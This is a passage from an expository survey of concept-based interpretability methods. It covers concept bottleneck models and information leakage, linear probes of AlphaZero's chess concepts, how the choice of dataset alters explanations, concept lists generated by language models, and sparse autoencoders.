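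The two test tasks were grading arthritis from 0 to 3 on 36,369 knee X-rays, with 10 clinical concepts, and identifying 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs, with 112 yes/no attributes such as wing colour. X-ray errors below are root-mean-square errors, and bird errors are percentages. The concept errors for the ordinary network come from linear probes.

| Model | X-ray grade | X-ray concepts | Bird species | Bird attributes |
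|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0 | 3.4 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3 | 3.4 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9 | 3.1 |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5 | 9.3 |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays. Radiologists use the same concepts to assign the grade, so the list was close to ideal. The bottleneck did reduce accuracy on the birds, but the joint model recovered most of the loss by adjusting its concept estimates to help identify the species. The probes did worse than the bottlenecks in both tasks. Koh and colleagues conclude that when designers already know which concepts practitioners use, it helps to train on those concepts directly instead of looking for them afterwards.

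The main attraction of a bottleneck is that a person can correct a concept and see how the answer changes. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing some of the model's concept estimates with the true labels. Correcting two concepts per X-ray reduced the error in the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3. A bottleneck can also discourage shortcuts. The researchers pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then reassigned the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network got the species wrong 63% of the time, and the joint bottleneck 48%. The researchers do not expect this benefit from an arbitrary list of concepts.

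Corrections work only if the estimate for "bone spur" really represents bone spurs. Koh and colleagues also trained a joint X-ray model with λ = 0.01, which gave the concepts little weight. Replacing its estimates with the true labels made its grades slightly worse. The final stage had learned to use the estimates for information other than the concepts they were named after.

Researchers call this leakage: the concept estimates carry extra information that helps with the answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) traces the diagnosis to a 2021 study in which joint training caused substantial leakage. It also describes an experiment in which bottleneck models still produced values for a concept after researchers covered the part of the image containing it. The bird labels help explain this. Because the original labels were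 noisy, Koh and colleagues used a majority vote within each species. If most crows in the data had black wings, every crow got that label. A network that recognises a crow by its head can then predict "black wings" without seeing the wings.

### Who supplies the labels?

The bottleneck models need the most work, because somebody has to label every concept on every training image. That is about 364,000 labels for the X-rays and 1.3 million for the birds. Some labels require expertise. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) describes a set of chest X-rays with 13 attributes. A layperson can see a fracture, but recognising an enlarged heart takes a nurse or physician, and some of the other attributes take a radiologist. Koh and colleagues argue that labelling may still be worth the effort in medicine, where collecting a new case can require an invasive procedure and a doctor may already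 be looking at the image. On their X-rays, a sequential bottleneck trained on a quarter of the data did about as well as an ordinary network trained on all of it.

Network Dissection needs pixel-level outlines, which are slow to draw, but anyone can reuse them for another image network. TCAV needs only a folder of examples for each concept. The analyst still has to choose the examples well, because the direction TCAV learns from them captures whatever they have in common. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to the concept "CEO", pinstripes ranked highest.

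Language models now do much of this work. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), a language model proposes concepts for each class, and a filter removes near-duplicates, phrases longer than 30 characters and anything too close in meaning to a class name. Without that last rule, the explanation for "zebra" could be just a synonym. Across five lists generated for CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, the language model proposed on average 26 concepts per class and the filter kept 17.

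Other models can then supply the labels. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) distinguishes three approaches. The first scores how well an image matches a phrase, using a network that represents images and text in the same space. The second uses an object detector that accepts any phrase as its target. The third and simplest is to ask a vision-language model whether the concept is present in the image. Canizales and colleagues use no labelled images. They average the representations of several captions that mention a concept, then use a linear map to relate the average to the activations of the classifier they want to explain.

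Sinha and Zhang still class methods that use language models as annotators as supervised, which seems right, since each concept is named before anyone looks for it in the model. But a detector trained on such labels learns to reproduce the labelling model's use of a concept such as "striped", including its mistakes. A list of concepts generated from class names will also tend to contain what people usually say about those classes. In *Caption Bottleneck Models*, Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) object to such lists because they restrict discovery. They instead have a model describe each image freely, train a classifier on the descriptions alone, and then extract the important concepts from that classifier. The classifier receives visual information only through the descriptions, so it can't use any detail that the captioning model leaves out.

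### Chess concepts inside AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues chose AlphaZero as a test because it never saw a human game. If human chess concepts are easy to read from its activations, they did not get there by imitation. Finding human concepts in an image classifier is not very surprising, because it learns from categories that people chose.

Labelling is also easy in chess, because the concepts are functions of the position and a computer can label as many positions as the researchers want. They took 93 functions from Stockfish 8, whose hand-written evaluation combines scores for features such as material, mobility, king safety, threats and passed pawns. Many of the 93 are versions of the same concept for White, Black or the difference between them, and for different phases of the game. The researchers wrote another 116 functions themselves, including ones for forks, pins, isolated pawns,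 whether a player can capture the opponent's queen, and whether the opponent could give checkmate at once if it were their turn.

They computed the concepts and the network's activations for positions from 100,000 human games. For each concept, layer and saved stage of training, they then fitted a linear probe. With zₙ for a layer's activations on position n and cₙ for the value of the concept, the probe for a numerical concept minimises

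(1/N) Σₙ (w·zₙ + b − cₙ)² + λ (Σᵢ |wᵢ| + |b|).

The last term penalises large weights and drives most of them to exactly zero, which makes the probe sparse. With so many activations in a layer, an unrestricted probe could easily fit chance patterns in the training data. Sparsity also prevents the probe from computing a complicated concept itself by combining thousands of activations. For yes/no concepts, the probe's output goes through a logistic function and the score is 2 × accuracy − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. This scale is much like that of r², the share of variance explained, which is used for numerical concepts.

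McGrath and colleagues added two controls. They trained probes on the network's raw input, to see what its layers contributed, and on random numbers in place of a concept, to check that the probes could not fit just anything. Many concepts were easier to predict from the layers than from the raw input, even though layers cannot add information about the position and can only make it easier to use. For example, the difference between the two players' material is an exact weighted sum of the input, but the sum includes all 640 numbers that record where the pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens stand, which is too many for a sparse probe. The difference became predictable only after training, and more so in deeper layers, which suggests that the network had gathered it into relatively few activations.

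The researchers displayed the scores on grids, which they call "what-when-where plots", with layers on one axis and training steps on the other. All the probes for a concept use the same positions and the same procedure, so differences within a grid must come from the network. For Stockfish's total score, r² was very low at first, began to rise substantially after 16,000 training steps and levelled off at about 128,000. From 64,000 steps onwards, it was above 0.75 after ten layers. A weighted sum of a small fraction of the activations can therefore predict most of the variation in the score of a program that AlphaZero never learned from. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) cites another example from these plots, the bishop pair, which is clearest very late in training and in the middle to late layers.

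Many concepts began to emerge around step 32,000 of training, and a second run gave similar plots. The score for the checkmate threat kept rising through the layers. Since this concept depends on what the opponent could do next, McGrath and colleagues infer that the network looks at least one move ahead without AlphaZero's search program.

The probes did poorly on other concepts, such as the number of pawns on the same colour of square as a player's bishop, and for a few they scored close to zero at every layer. Many of the failures involved pawns. The network may not represent these concepts, or the probes may be too sparse to detect them. There are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces, so a probe may need more weights to cover them.

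### Explaining the value of a position

The probes show what someone can read from the activations. To relate concepts to what AlphaZero computes, McGrath and colleagues fitted surrogates for its value, all of the same form:

v̂ = tanh(w·c + b),

where c is a list of concept values, w holds one weight for each and tanh squeezes the result, as in AlphaZero's own value calculation. Tanh also captures the fact that an extra pawn matters less when a player is already winning. Suppose that b is 0, a pawn has a weight of 0.2 and a queen 1.8. Being a pawn ahead is then worth tanh(0.2) ≈ 0.20, but adding a pawn to an extra queen raises the value only from 0.95 to 0.96.

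In the version that uses only piece counts, the weights settled near the textbook values after about 128,000 steps. This result depended on minimising the average absolute error, because squared error systematically gave weights that were too small.

They then tried a richer set of six Stockfish scores: material, imbalance, mobility, king safety, threats and space. They divided each score by its standard deviation to make the weights comparable. Material mattered first, from about 16,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility gained weight from about 32,000 steps, while the weight on space appeared late and stayed small. Imbalance, which scores combinations of pieces such as a pair of bishops against a bishop and a knight, had a small negative weight and contributed almost nothing.

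Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, provided a check that did not depend on the six variables. Before seeing any of the other results, he looked at samples of 100 games between successive versions of the network. He judged that the network had a crude grasp of material at 16,000 steps and a solid one at 32,000. The next version was better mainly at king safety, and the one after that at telling which attacks would succeed. The weights suggest the same order.

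The agreement makes the surrogate more believable as a summary of AlphaZero's style. The individual weights are less certain because the six scores overlap. A position with many threats against the king will affect both "threats" and "king safety", and omitting one score would change the weight of the other. The positions also come from human games, so the fit may differ for the kinds of position AlphaZero tends to play.

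### Twelve positions that the probe misjudged

An r² of 0.75 leaves a quarter of the variance unexplained. Part of that must be noise or the limitations of the probe, but McGrath and colleagues wondered whether some of it reflected a real disagreement between the two programs. They examined the probe for Stockfish's total score at layer 10 of the fully trained network, looking at the worst 0.05% of its errors on the test positions, about 15 out of 30,000. In 12 of them, the probe's prediction was more favourable to White than Stockfish's score, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen.

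The probe learned to predict Stockfish's score from the activations of AlphaZero's network, and its errors probably come from a difference in how the two programs search. Stockfish searches further when pieces are being exchanged, so its scoring function doesn't need to account for a queen that is about to be captured. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to take the threatened queen into account. The probe's predictions were wrong where the activations reflected a capture that Stockfish's score left out.

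The list of concepts did not include the pattern that the scores differ when a queen is hanging. The researchers found it by looking for what the failures had in common, in the first combination of concept, layer and training stage they tried. They still expect such cases to be exceptional, and in many others a large error probably means only that the probe failed. For a simple concept such as "both players have a rook or queen on the same open file", an error can't reflect a difference in evaluation.

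### Confounders and the choice of Stockfish

Testing a probe on held-out positions can't rule out a confounder, because anything that reliably accompanies the concept will also be present in those positions. The usual remedy is to change only the concept, but this can be impossible in chess. For example, if a queen is shielding its king from attack, moving the queen out of danger also puts the king in check. Editing the network's activations instead avoids illegal positions, but McGrath and colleagues warn that it may push the network into states it never normally reaches, where its later computations make no sense. Experiments on Othello-GPT show that editing activations can work, at least in a simpler game.

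*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) uses the Stockfish 8 concepts without a probe. It computes how much the moves that each layer of Leela, another chess network, would choose change each concept on average. This measures the moves' effect on a concept whether or not the concept is readable from the activations. The effect could still be due to a confounder, since a layer may choose moves on some other basis and improve a concept such as mobility as a side effect.

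Stockfish is an arbitrary standard, as McGrath and colleagues acknowledge. Other engines, other versions of Stockfish and individual grandmasters would all score positions differently. They chose version 8 because it had played matches against AlphaZero, and people had already compared the two in detail, including in a widely read book about the games. In version 12, released in 2020, Stockfish's developers replaced the hand-written function with a small neural network as the main evaluation. The concepts in the AlphaZero study therefore partly reflect how programmers scored chess positions in 2016.

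This matters most for concepts that involve judgement. "Threats" combines which threats exist with a judgement of how much each is worth. When the probe for it scores low, AlphaZero may be computing the threats but valuing them differently. The high score for "can capture the queen", which involves no such judgement, suggests that AlphaZero computes at least some threats.

### A first look beyond the list

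A fixed list of concepts can't reveal one that nobody put on it. McGrath and colleagues say that relying on such a list biases their picture of AlphaZero towards the concepts they chose, so they also tried non-negative matrix factorisation, which breaks the activations into recurring parts without using concept labels.

Each layer of the network has 256 activations for each square of the board. The researchers took 10,000 positions and stacked the squares into a matrix Z with 640,000 rows and 256 columns. They then looked for two smaller matrices whose product approximates it,

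Z ≈ ΩF,

where F contains 36 patterns of 256 activations, called factors, and Ω says how much of each factor is present on each square. No entry in either matrix may be negative, so factors can add up but can't cancel out. To interpret a factor, a person draws its 64 weights on the chessboard for a number of positions and looks for a rule.

Some rules were easy to see. One factor in the first layer marked squares up to three away that the player's pieces could reach by moving diagonally towards the upper right. Later layers extended the range, as expected in a network where each step passes information only between neighbouring squares. A factor in layer 3 counted how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square. Another seemed to mark good moves for the current player, such as capturing an undefended queen.

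McGrath and colleagues also looked at single activations and found some in the first layer that responded to either a bishop or a queen on a particular square. Chess players have separate names for these pieces, but both move the same way along diagonals.

Each of the 20 layers had 36 factors, making 720 to interpret, and most of those in the later layers remain unexplained. This may be because the number of factors was wrong, or because the deeper activations no longer correspond to the board squares at their positions. Even the readable factors have only provisional names, which the researchers say need quantitative tests, ideally by changing the input. A later project, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts that human players lack and taught some of them to grandmasters.

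## What happens when the list of concepts lacks the one that matters?

An explanation may fit a model's behaviour well even when the list of concepts lacks the one the model uses. If a listed concept usually occurs together with the missing one, the fitted formula attributes the missing concept's effect to the listed one. The reader then sees a fairly good score beside a plausible concept that the model doesn't use.

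Let U and C be fair coin flips, each 0 or 1, that agree 90% of the time. The model's output f is simply U, and the list contains only C. The covariance of the two is 0.45 − 0.25 = 0.2 and the variance of C is 0.25, so the best linear formula is

f ≈ 0.8C + 0.1,

with an R² of 0.64. Anyone who changes C and leaves U alone will see no change in the output. Once U joins the list, it gets a weight of 1 and C's weight falls from 0.8 to 0, although the model is the same as before. The 0.8 was a correct answer to another question, namely how much the output tends to differ between inputs with C and inputs without it.

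Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. If the output is aC + bU and U is missing from the list, the fitted weight on C is

a + bδ, where δ = Cov(C, U) / Var(C).

δ depends only on the data. For two fair bits that agree with probability p, it is 2p − 1. If C and U agreed on half the inputs, C would get no weight. If they agreed on 10% of the inputs, its weight would be −0.8, and the same model would seem to respond to C in the opposite direction.

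### One classifier, two labelled datasets

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested how much the labelled data affect an explanation. They explained the same network, which sorts photographs into 365 types of scene, once using ADE20k (19,733 labelled images) and once using Pascal (10,103). Both sets are part of Broden, the collection that Network Dissection uses.

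Their simplest method was a logistic regression that predicts the network's output from the concept labels, with a penalty that favours short explanations. These are the concepts with the largest weights for three of the scenes:

| Scene | Explained with ADE20k | Explained with Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tyre, sky, dog, water, signboard |
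| Legislative chamber | seat, chair, pedestal, flag, witness stand | microphone, book, paper |

They also ran Network Dissection with each dataset and compared the labels for 123 neurons. Of these, 60 got very different labels according to the main text, or 69 according to the full list in the appendix. Neuron 239, for example, was labelled a "pool table" detector with ADE20k and a "horse" detector with Pascal. A neuron can respond to two unrelated things, but only 7 of the 69 passed the method's threshold for both labels.

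TCAV's two directions for the same concept, one learned from each dataset, had a mean cosine similarity of 0.078 across 32 concepts, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Random directions in a layer of 512 activations, the size used here, typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so the resemblance was slight. Each direction still detected its concept reasonably well on its own dataset. When activations are correlated, two very different directions can classify images in much the same way, so the two detectors may still agree about which images contain the concept. But TCAV measures how the class score changes along a direction, and that can differ a lot between the two.

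The two datasets differ in their images as well as their labels. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images. Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room. The change in labels and the change in images could each alter how much credit a concept gets, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Also, no one knows what this network uses to recognise a hockey arena. "Plaything and road" is hard to believe, but "grandstand and ice rink" may seem plausible mainly because that is how we would recognise one.

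Ramaswamy and colleagues also estimated how much of the network anyone could explain with each dataset. They retrained only the network's last layer, using the dataset's images, to imitate the original network's predictions. Even with all the learned features, the copy matched only 75.7% of the predictions on ADE20k and 63.7% on Pascal. A formula restricted to the labelled concepts is unlikely to do better. The team recommends using labelled images that resemble the model's training data, but admits that few such datasets exist.

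### Concepts that are harder to learn than the answer

Ramaswamy and colleagues found that concepts are often harder to learn than the classes they are used to explain. If a network recognises bedrooms by first recognising beds, we would expect beds to be easier to learn. They measured how easily each was learned by average precision, which is how well a classifier ranks the images that contain something above those that don't, and adjusted it for how common each thing is. The median was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. In the bird dataset that Koh and colleagues used for their bottleneck models, it was 2.3% for the attributes and 65.9% for the species.

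"Bathroom" scored 43.3%. In one method's explanation of it, the five most important concepts were toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, which scored between 9.6% and 39.9%. The network may be responding to some overall look that is easier to learn than any of these fixtures. The explanation would then include the fixtures because they are found in the same rooms.

The comparison does favour the classes. Their scores come from networks trained to recognise them, while each concept got only a linear classifier on the features of a network trained for other categories, sometimes with little more than ten positive examples. A network could also combine several unreliable detectors into a reliable answer. So a hard-to-learn concept in an explanation is a reason for suspicion, but not proof that the network doesn't use it.

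### How a concept score can carry something else

A concept bottleneck model can have this problem even though its final stage receives only the concept estimates. Most of these models use soft estimates, such as a probability of 0.83 that a bird has black wings, rather than a hard yes or no. A soft estimate can carry information beyond the concept itself.

Suppose that a bottleneck has a single slot, labelled C, and that the model learns to fill it like this:

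| | U = 0 | U = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| C = 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| C = 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the slot gives the correct value of C every time. A final stage flexible enough to tell the four numbers apart can also read U from them, so it gets every answer right. C has no influence on the answer, even though it is the only concept shown and both accuracies are perfect.

This is leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines it as the information about the answer y that the soft scores ĉ add to the hard values c:

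I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

where H is the uncertainty that remains. In the example, knowing C leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about U and the soft score removes all of it, so the leakage is 0.47 bits.

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) tried to predict whether a handwritten digit is odd or even from two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true value of both concepts was always "no" and a model that used only those values could do no better than chance. They trained one network to predict the two concepts, froze it, and then trained a second network to predict odd or even from the first network's two probabilities. The second network was right 69% of the time.

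The first network was trained without the odd-or-even task, so joint training can't be the cause. Its probabilities depend on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", and that distance varies with the shape of the digit. The "is a 4" score correlated at −0.72 with the main direction of variation among the images, and a classifier given only an image's position along this direction could tell odd from even 86% of the time.

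In their other experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues left out a concept that mattered. The answer was "yes" when at least two of three independent quantities were positive, but the bottleneck had slots for only two of them. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a random "yes" case scores higher than a random "no" case. The true values of the two listed concepts allow an AUC of at most 0.875. The jointly trained model reached 0.999 because its two slots also carried information about the third quantity. When they examined the final stage, one of the listed concepts seemed more important than it was in the true rule. Adding a spare, unlabelled slot didn't solve the problem, because the slot did not reliably come to represent the missing concept.

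### Leakage that the usual scores miss

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical medical example. A model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not on the list of concepts. If the score for tumour grade also encodes the model's estimate of whether the cancer has spread, a doctor who corrects the grade will change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade.

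Accuracy alone may not show that a concept is missing. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on artificial pictures of simple shapes, and both were 100% accurate on the concepts and on the task. They then replaced the models' concept estimates with the true values. One model did as well as a final stage trained on the true values, and the other scored 67 percentage points lower than that stage.

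They therefore measure leakage directly, as the information in each slot about the answer, or about the other concepts, beyond what the true concept provides. They removed a significant fraction of the concepts from five datasets and trained models on each with three strengths of concept training. Leakage increased in 14 of 15 cases. It also increased in 7 of 9 cases when the concepts were complete but the final stage was linear and the true rule was not. A model can evidently use its concept scores to make up for a final stage that is too simple, as well as for a list that is too short. These measurements also have errors. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, found on synthetic data that the stability of their leakage estimate depended on the type of classifier used to compute it.

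In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue that slots carry extra information because the training objective rewards a slot for predicting its concept but doesn't penalise it for carrying anything else. They add a penalty for any part of a slot's value that the concept's true label can't predict. In one test, models had to identify an object's shape from concepts that covered other properties of the scene. An ordinary bottleneck was 99.9% accurate, but accuracy fell to 24.9% with the strongest penalty. The concept estimates were still perfect, so nearly all of the ordinary model's success had come from information that its concepts did not contain.

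Accuracy fell much less for birds. With 12 of the 27 attribute groups on the list, the strongest penalty reduced it from 77.6% to 73.5%. The listed attributes predict the species well, so the model had less to gain from leakage.

### Should the leak be closed?

A simpler remedy is to pass only hard yes/no values to the final stage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on data in which the concepts were uninformative by design. Soft scores still gave high accuracy, while hard values brought it down to about 50%, as expected for uninformative concepts. (Sinha and Zhang's survey mistakenly cites the 2021 experiments as evidence that hard concepts leak more.) Hard values can still leak information, though, because k of them can form 2ᵏ patterns. Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of meaningless yes/no concepts captured a surprising amount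 about the digits.

A model with hard concepts can be almost as accurate as one with soft concepts. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park (2026) found that the soft model was 39.3% accurate on the CIFAR-100 pictures and the hard one 38.0%. Park's own design also uses hard concepts, but it learns which of them tend to occur together, so correcting one also updates the others. It was 40.0% accurate and showed no sign of leakage in Park's tests.

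Preventing the leak does not add the missing concept to the list. In the example with U and C, a hard bottleneck would answer with C and be right 90% of the time. Its explanation would be true of the model, which now uses C, but the model would be wrong whenever C and U disagree.

In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) objects to this because complete lists are rare outside benchmarks, and a model restricted to an incomplete list will often be too inaccurate to be useful. Espinosa Zarlenga would rather allow leakage and keep it from interfering with the concepts. During training, the method fills in the true concept values and penalises the model if it still gets the answer wrong. This encourages the model to use the concept slots for the concepts and to store any other information it needs elsewhere.

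The main test used the bird photographs with only 22 concepts. A model with 500 extra, unlabelled activations identified 73.3% of the birds, against 47.6% for a model without leakage. Its concept estimates were about equally good, and it responded better to corrections. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights in the two models' final stages. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, about as many as for two leak-free models trained from different random starting points. Without the special training, only 2.0 were the same.

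That is good evidence against the assumption in many earlier papers that leakage must ruin corrections. It is weaker evidence about the explanation, because five hundred small weights can matter a great deal together without any of them reaching the top five, and here the unlisted information added about 26 percentage points of accuracy. The leak-free model is also a doubtful standard for judging which concepts deserve credit. Its final stage learned from the same 22 concepts, so it may credit a listed concept for the effect of a missing one, as the regression did with C. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a leak-free model also offers only a partial one.

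Parisini and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion for high-risk uses. They advise designers to check first how well any classifier can predict the answer from the true concept values. If none does well enough and no more labelled concepts are available, they would not use a concept-based model for that task. The disagreement is partly about purpose. Some leakage is acceptable to someone who wants an accurate assistant that accepts corrections, but not to a doctor who has to justify a treatment from the displayed concepts.

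### Longer lists, written by machines

An obvious response to a missing concept is to have language models propose more concepts. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* uses about 17 per class. At that rate, a list for the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 could reach about 1,700 concepts if the classes shared none.

People struggle to use even a few dozen concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people online and showed them photographs with lists of 8, 16 or 32 concepts. The participants marked which concepts were present, saw how their choices affected the scores of four classes, and guessed which class the network had chosen. A comparison group saw example pictures from each class instead.

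| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts present that people recognised | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | – |
| Median time per image | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |
| Correct guesses of the network's answer | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |

The researchers had chosen images for which reading the concepts perfectly would always give the network's answer, so the wrong guesses were the participants' errors. Results varied widely between participants, and the small advantage over example pictures may not mean much. When offered explanations with 4 to 64 concepts, 82% of participants chose 8, 16 or 32, and 6% chose 64.

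Many of these models use a penalty on non-zero weights, which lets designers keep a long list of concepts and still show short explanations. But when several listed concepts overlap, the penalty tends to keep one and drop the rest, and it may drop the one that matters.

Adding more concepts does not always improve a list. *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compared concept lists written by language models with general, ready-made lists. The ready-made lists gave higher accuracy with all four networks tested, by 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points. The paper attributes the difference to spurious correlations and hallucinated associations in the generated lists.

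The labels are a separate source of error. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, isolated this error by using concept lists written by experts and having vision-language models do only the labelling. The models' labels sometimes differed considerably from the experts' labels, and a model's accuracy on its task was a poor indicator of the quality of its concepts. De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, report that CLIP, a network often used to score how well an image matches a phrase, is poor at identifying concepts even in pictures similar to those it learned from.

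A model can do well with bad labels because a long list of soft scores allows a lot of leakage. Park tested a bottleneck of this type, with concepts from a language model and scores from CLIP. Before training, Park shuffled the scores among the images, so that a whale might get the scores of a bicycle. The resulting model was still 65.3% accurate on CIFAR-100, almost as accurate as with the real scores, while guessing would give 1%. A hard bottleneck trained on shuffled labels stayed at 1%. Park had to switch off a filter that normally rejects all the shuffled concepts, so nobody would deploy this model by accident, but the result shows that the final stage can work even when the concepts are meaningless. Each soft score is a weighted sum of the underlying network's features, and with enough different sums the final stage can recover most of what the features contain, whatever the sums are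 called. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) accordingly uses lists of random phrases as a baseline for its real concepts.

Generated lists probably include the concept that matters more often than short handwritten lists do. However, Espinosa Zarlenga notes that models built on generated lists still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks, which suggests that the lists lack something the images contain. The method also needs concepts that people can put into words and a labelling model that is accurate on the subject, which is a problem in specialised fields. A language model lists features that ought to identify a class, so it can miss shortcuts. For example, when asked how to recognise a cucumber, it is unlikely to suggest a caption containing the word "cucumber", which was the shortcut that Kim and colleagues planted in their test of TCAV.

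A longer list can also make an omission harder to notice. Suppose that U is still missing but the list now has n stand-ins, each of which agrees with U 90% of the time and errs independently of the others. The best linear formula then has

R² = 0.64n / (1 + 0.64(n − 1)).

One stand-in gives 0.64, two give 0.78 and ten give 0.95, and the model uses none of them.

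## How are features learned without labels?

Every list of concepts in the last two sections began with somebody's guess, whether a doctor, a chess programmer or a language model made it. Researchers can instead search a model's own activations for recurring patterns and work out afterwards what the patterns mean. Poché and colleagues break this approach into four steps:

1. Choose a point in the network, run a large set of inputs through it and record the activations there.
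2. Learn a dictionary, which is a set of directions whose weighted sums approximately rebuild those activations.
3. Name the directions.
4. Measure how much each direction contributes to the model's output.

Nobody has to mention a concept until step 3.

### Clusters and factors

Clustering is the simplest way to carry out step 2. To explain an image classifier, a researcher cuts photographs into patches, runs each patch through the network and groups the patches with similar activations. The k-means algorithm forms these groups by placing k centres among the activations, assigning each patch to the nearest centre, moving each centre to the average of its patches, and repeating the last two steps until the groups stop changing. One group might contain wheels and another sky. But each patch belongs to only one group, so a patch showing a wheel on grass has to count as either wheel or grass.

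Matrix factorisation allows mixtures. It approximates a vector of activations h as

h ≈ Dz,

where the columns of D are the directions and z lists how much of each is present. Clustering is the special case in which one entry of z is 1 and the rest are 0. Principal component analysis (PCA) requires perpendicular directions and picks those along which the activations vary most. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for entries of z that vary independently of one another. McGrath and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorisation on AlphaZero. Many networks have negative activations, so researchers often use a variant in which only z has to be non-negative.

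PCA and the classical form of ICA cannot find more directions than there are activations, which is a serious limit if a network stores more concepts than it has neurons. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks do store more, by giving concepts overlapping directions, which would explain why a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that a whole dataset may span a great many concepts while a single sentence contains only a few. Superposition could work for this reason, and a suitable dictionary would then have many directions but use few at a time.

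### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of this kind. Its encoder turns the activations h into a longer list of feature activations z, and its decoder turns z back into an approximation of h:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and zᵢ is how active feature i is. Training adjusts the weights W and the biases b to minimise

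L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|.

The first term is the reconstruction loss. The second is an L1 penalty, which grows with total feature activation and so pushes most features to zero. Without this penalty, a dictionary with more features than dimensions could reconstruct the activations in countless ways, most of them meaningless. Penalizing the number of active features would be more direct, but that number doesn't change when a feature's activation changes slightly, so gradient descent can't minimize it. Designers also usually fix the length of each direction at 1. Otherwise training could halve every zᵢ and double every direction, which would reduce the penalty without setting any feature to zero.

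The other common way to enforce sparsity is TopK, which keeps the K largest feature activations for each input and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty.

### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose that a model has only two neurons at the chosen layer, and that an SAE has learned three features:

| Feature | Direction |
|---|---|
| Legal text | (1, 0) |
| French | (0, 1) |
| Recipe | (0.6, 0.8) |

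The first neuron is active for both legal texts and recipes, so nobody could name it after one concept. Now take an input with activations h = (3, 4). Let the encoder's weights equal the three directions, with zero biases and K = 1. The encoder computes

- legal text: 1 × 3 + 0 × 4 = 3
- French: 0 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 4
- recipe: 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5

TopK keeps only the 5, so z = (0, 0, 5). The decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), a perfect reconstruction. With ReLU alone, all three features would stay active and the decoder would return (6, 8). Training would then have to find other weights and biases that switch off the two unnecessary features.

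The L1 penalty favours the same feature. "Legal text" at 3 and "French" at 4 also rebuild the input exactly, but their total is 7, against 5 for "recipe" alone. However, the penalty also makes features look weaker than they are. With λ = 1, the loss for "recipe" at strength c is (5 − c)² + c, which is lowest at c = 4.5 rather than 5. Researchers call this effect shrinkage, and TopK avoids it.

If the input were actually a legal text in French with the same activations, (3, 4), the SAE would still label it a recipe. Sparsity is an assumption about which explanation of the activations is more likely, and these two numbers don't contain enough information to correct it when it is wrong. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, so their directions can overlap much less, but SAEs trained on them rely on the same assumption.

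### Current practice

Recent SAEs are much larger. The one in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) turns 512 activations into 8,192 features and keeps between 64 and 256 of them. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) uses 65,536 features for 4,096 activations, trains on a billion tokens and keeps an average of 128 features per token. A trained encoder needs only one matrix multiplication for each vector of activations, while older dictionary-learning algorithms solve a new optimisation problem for each one, which would be very slow at this scale.

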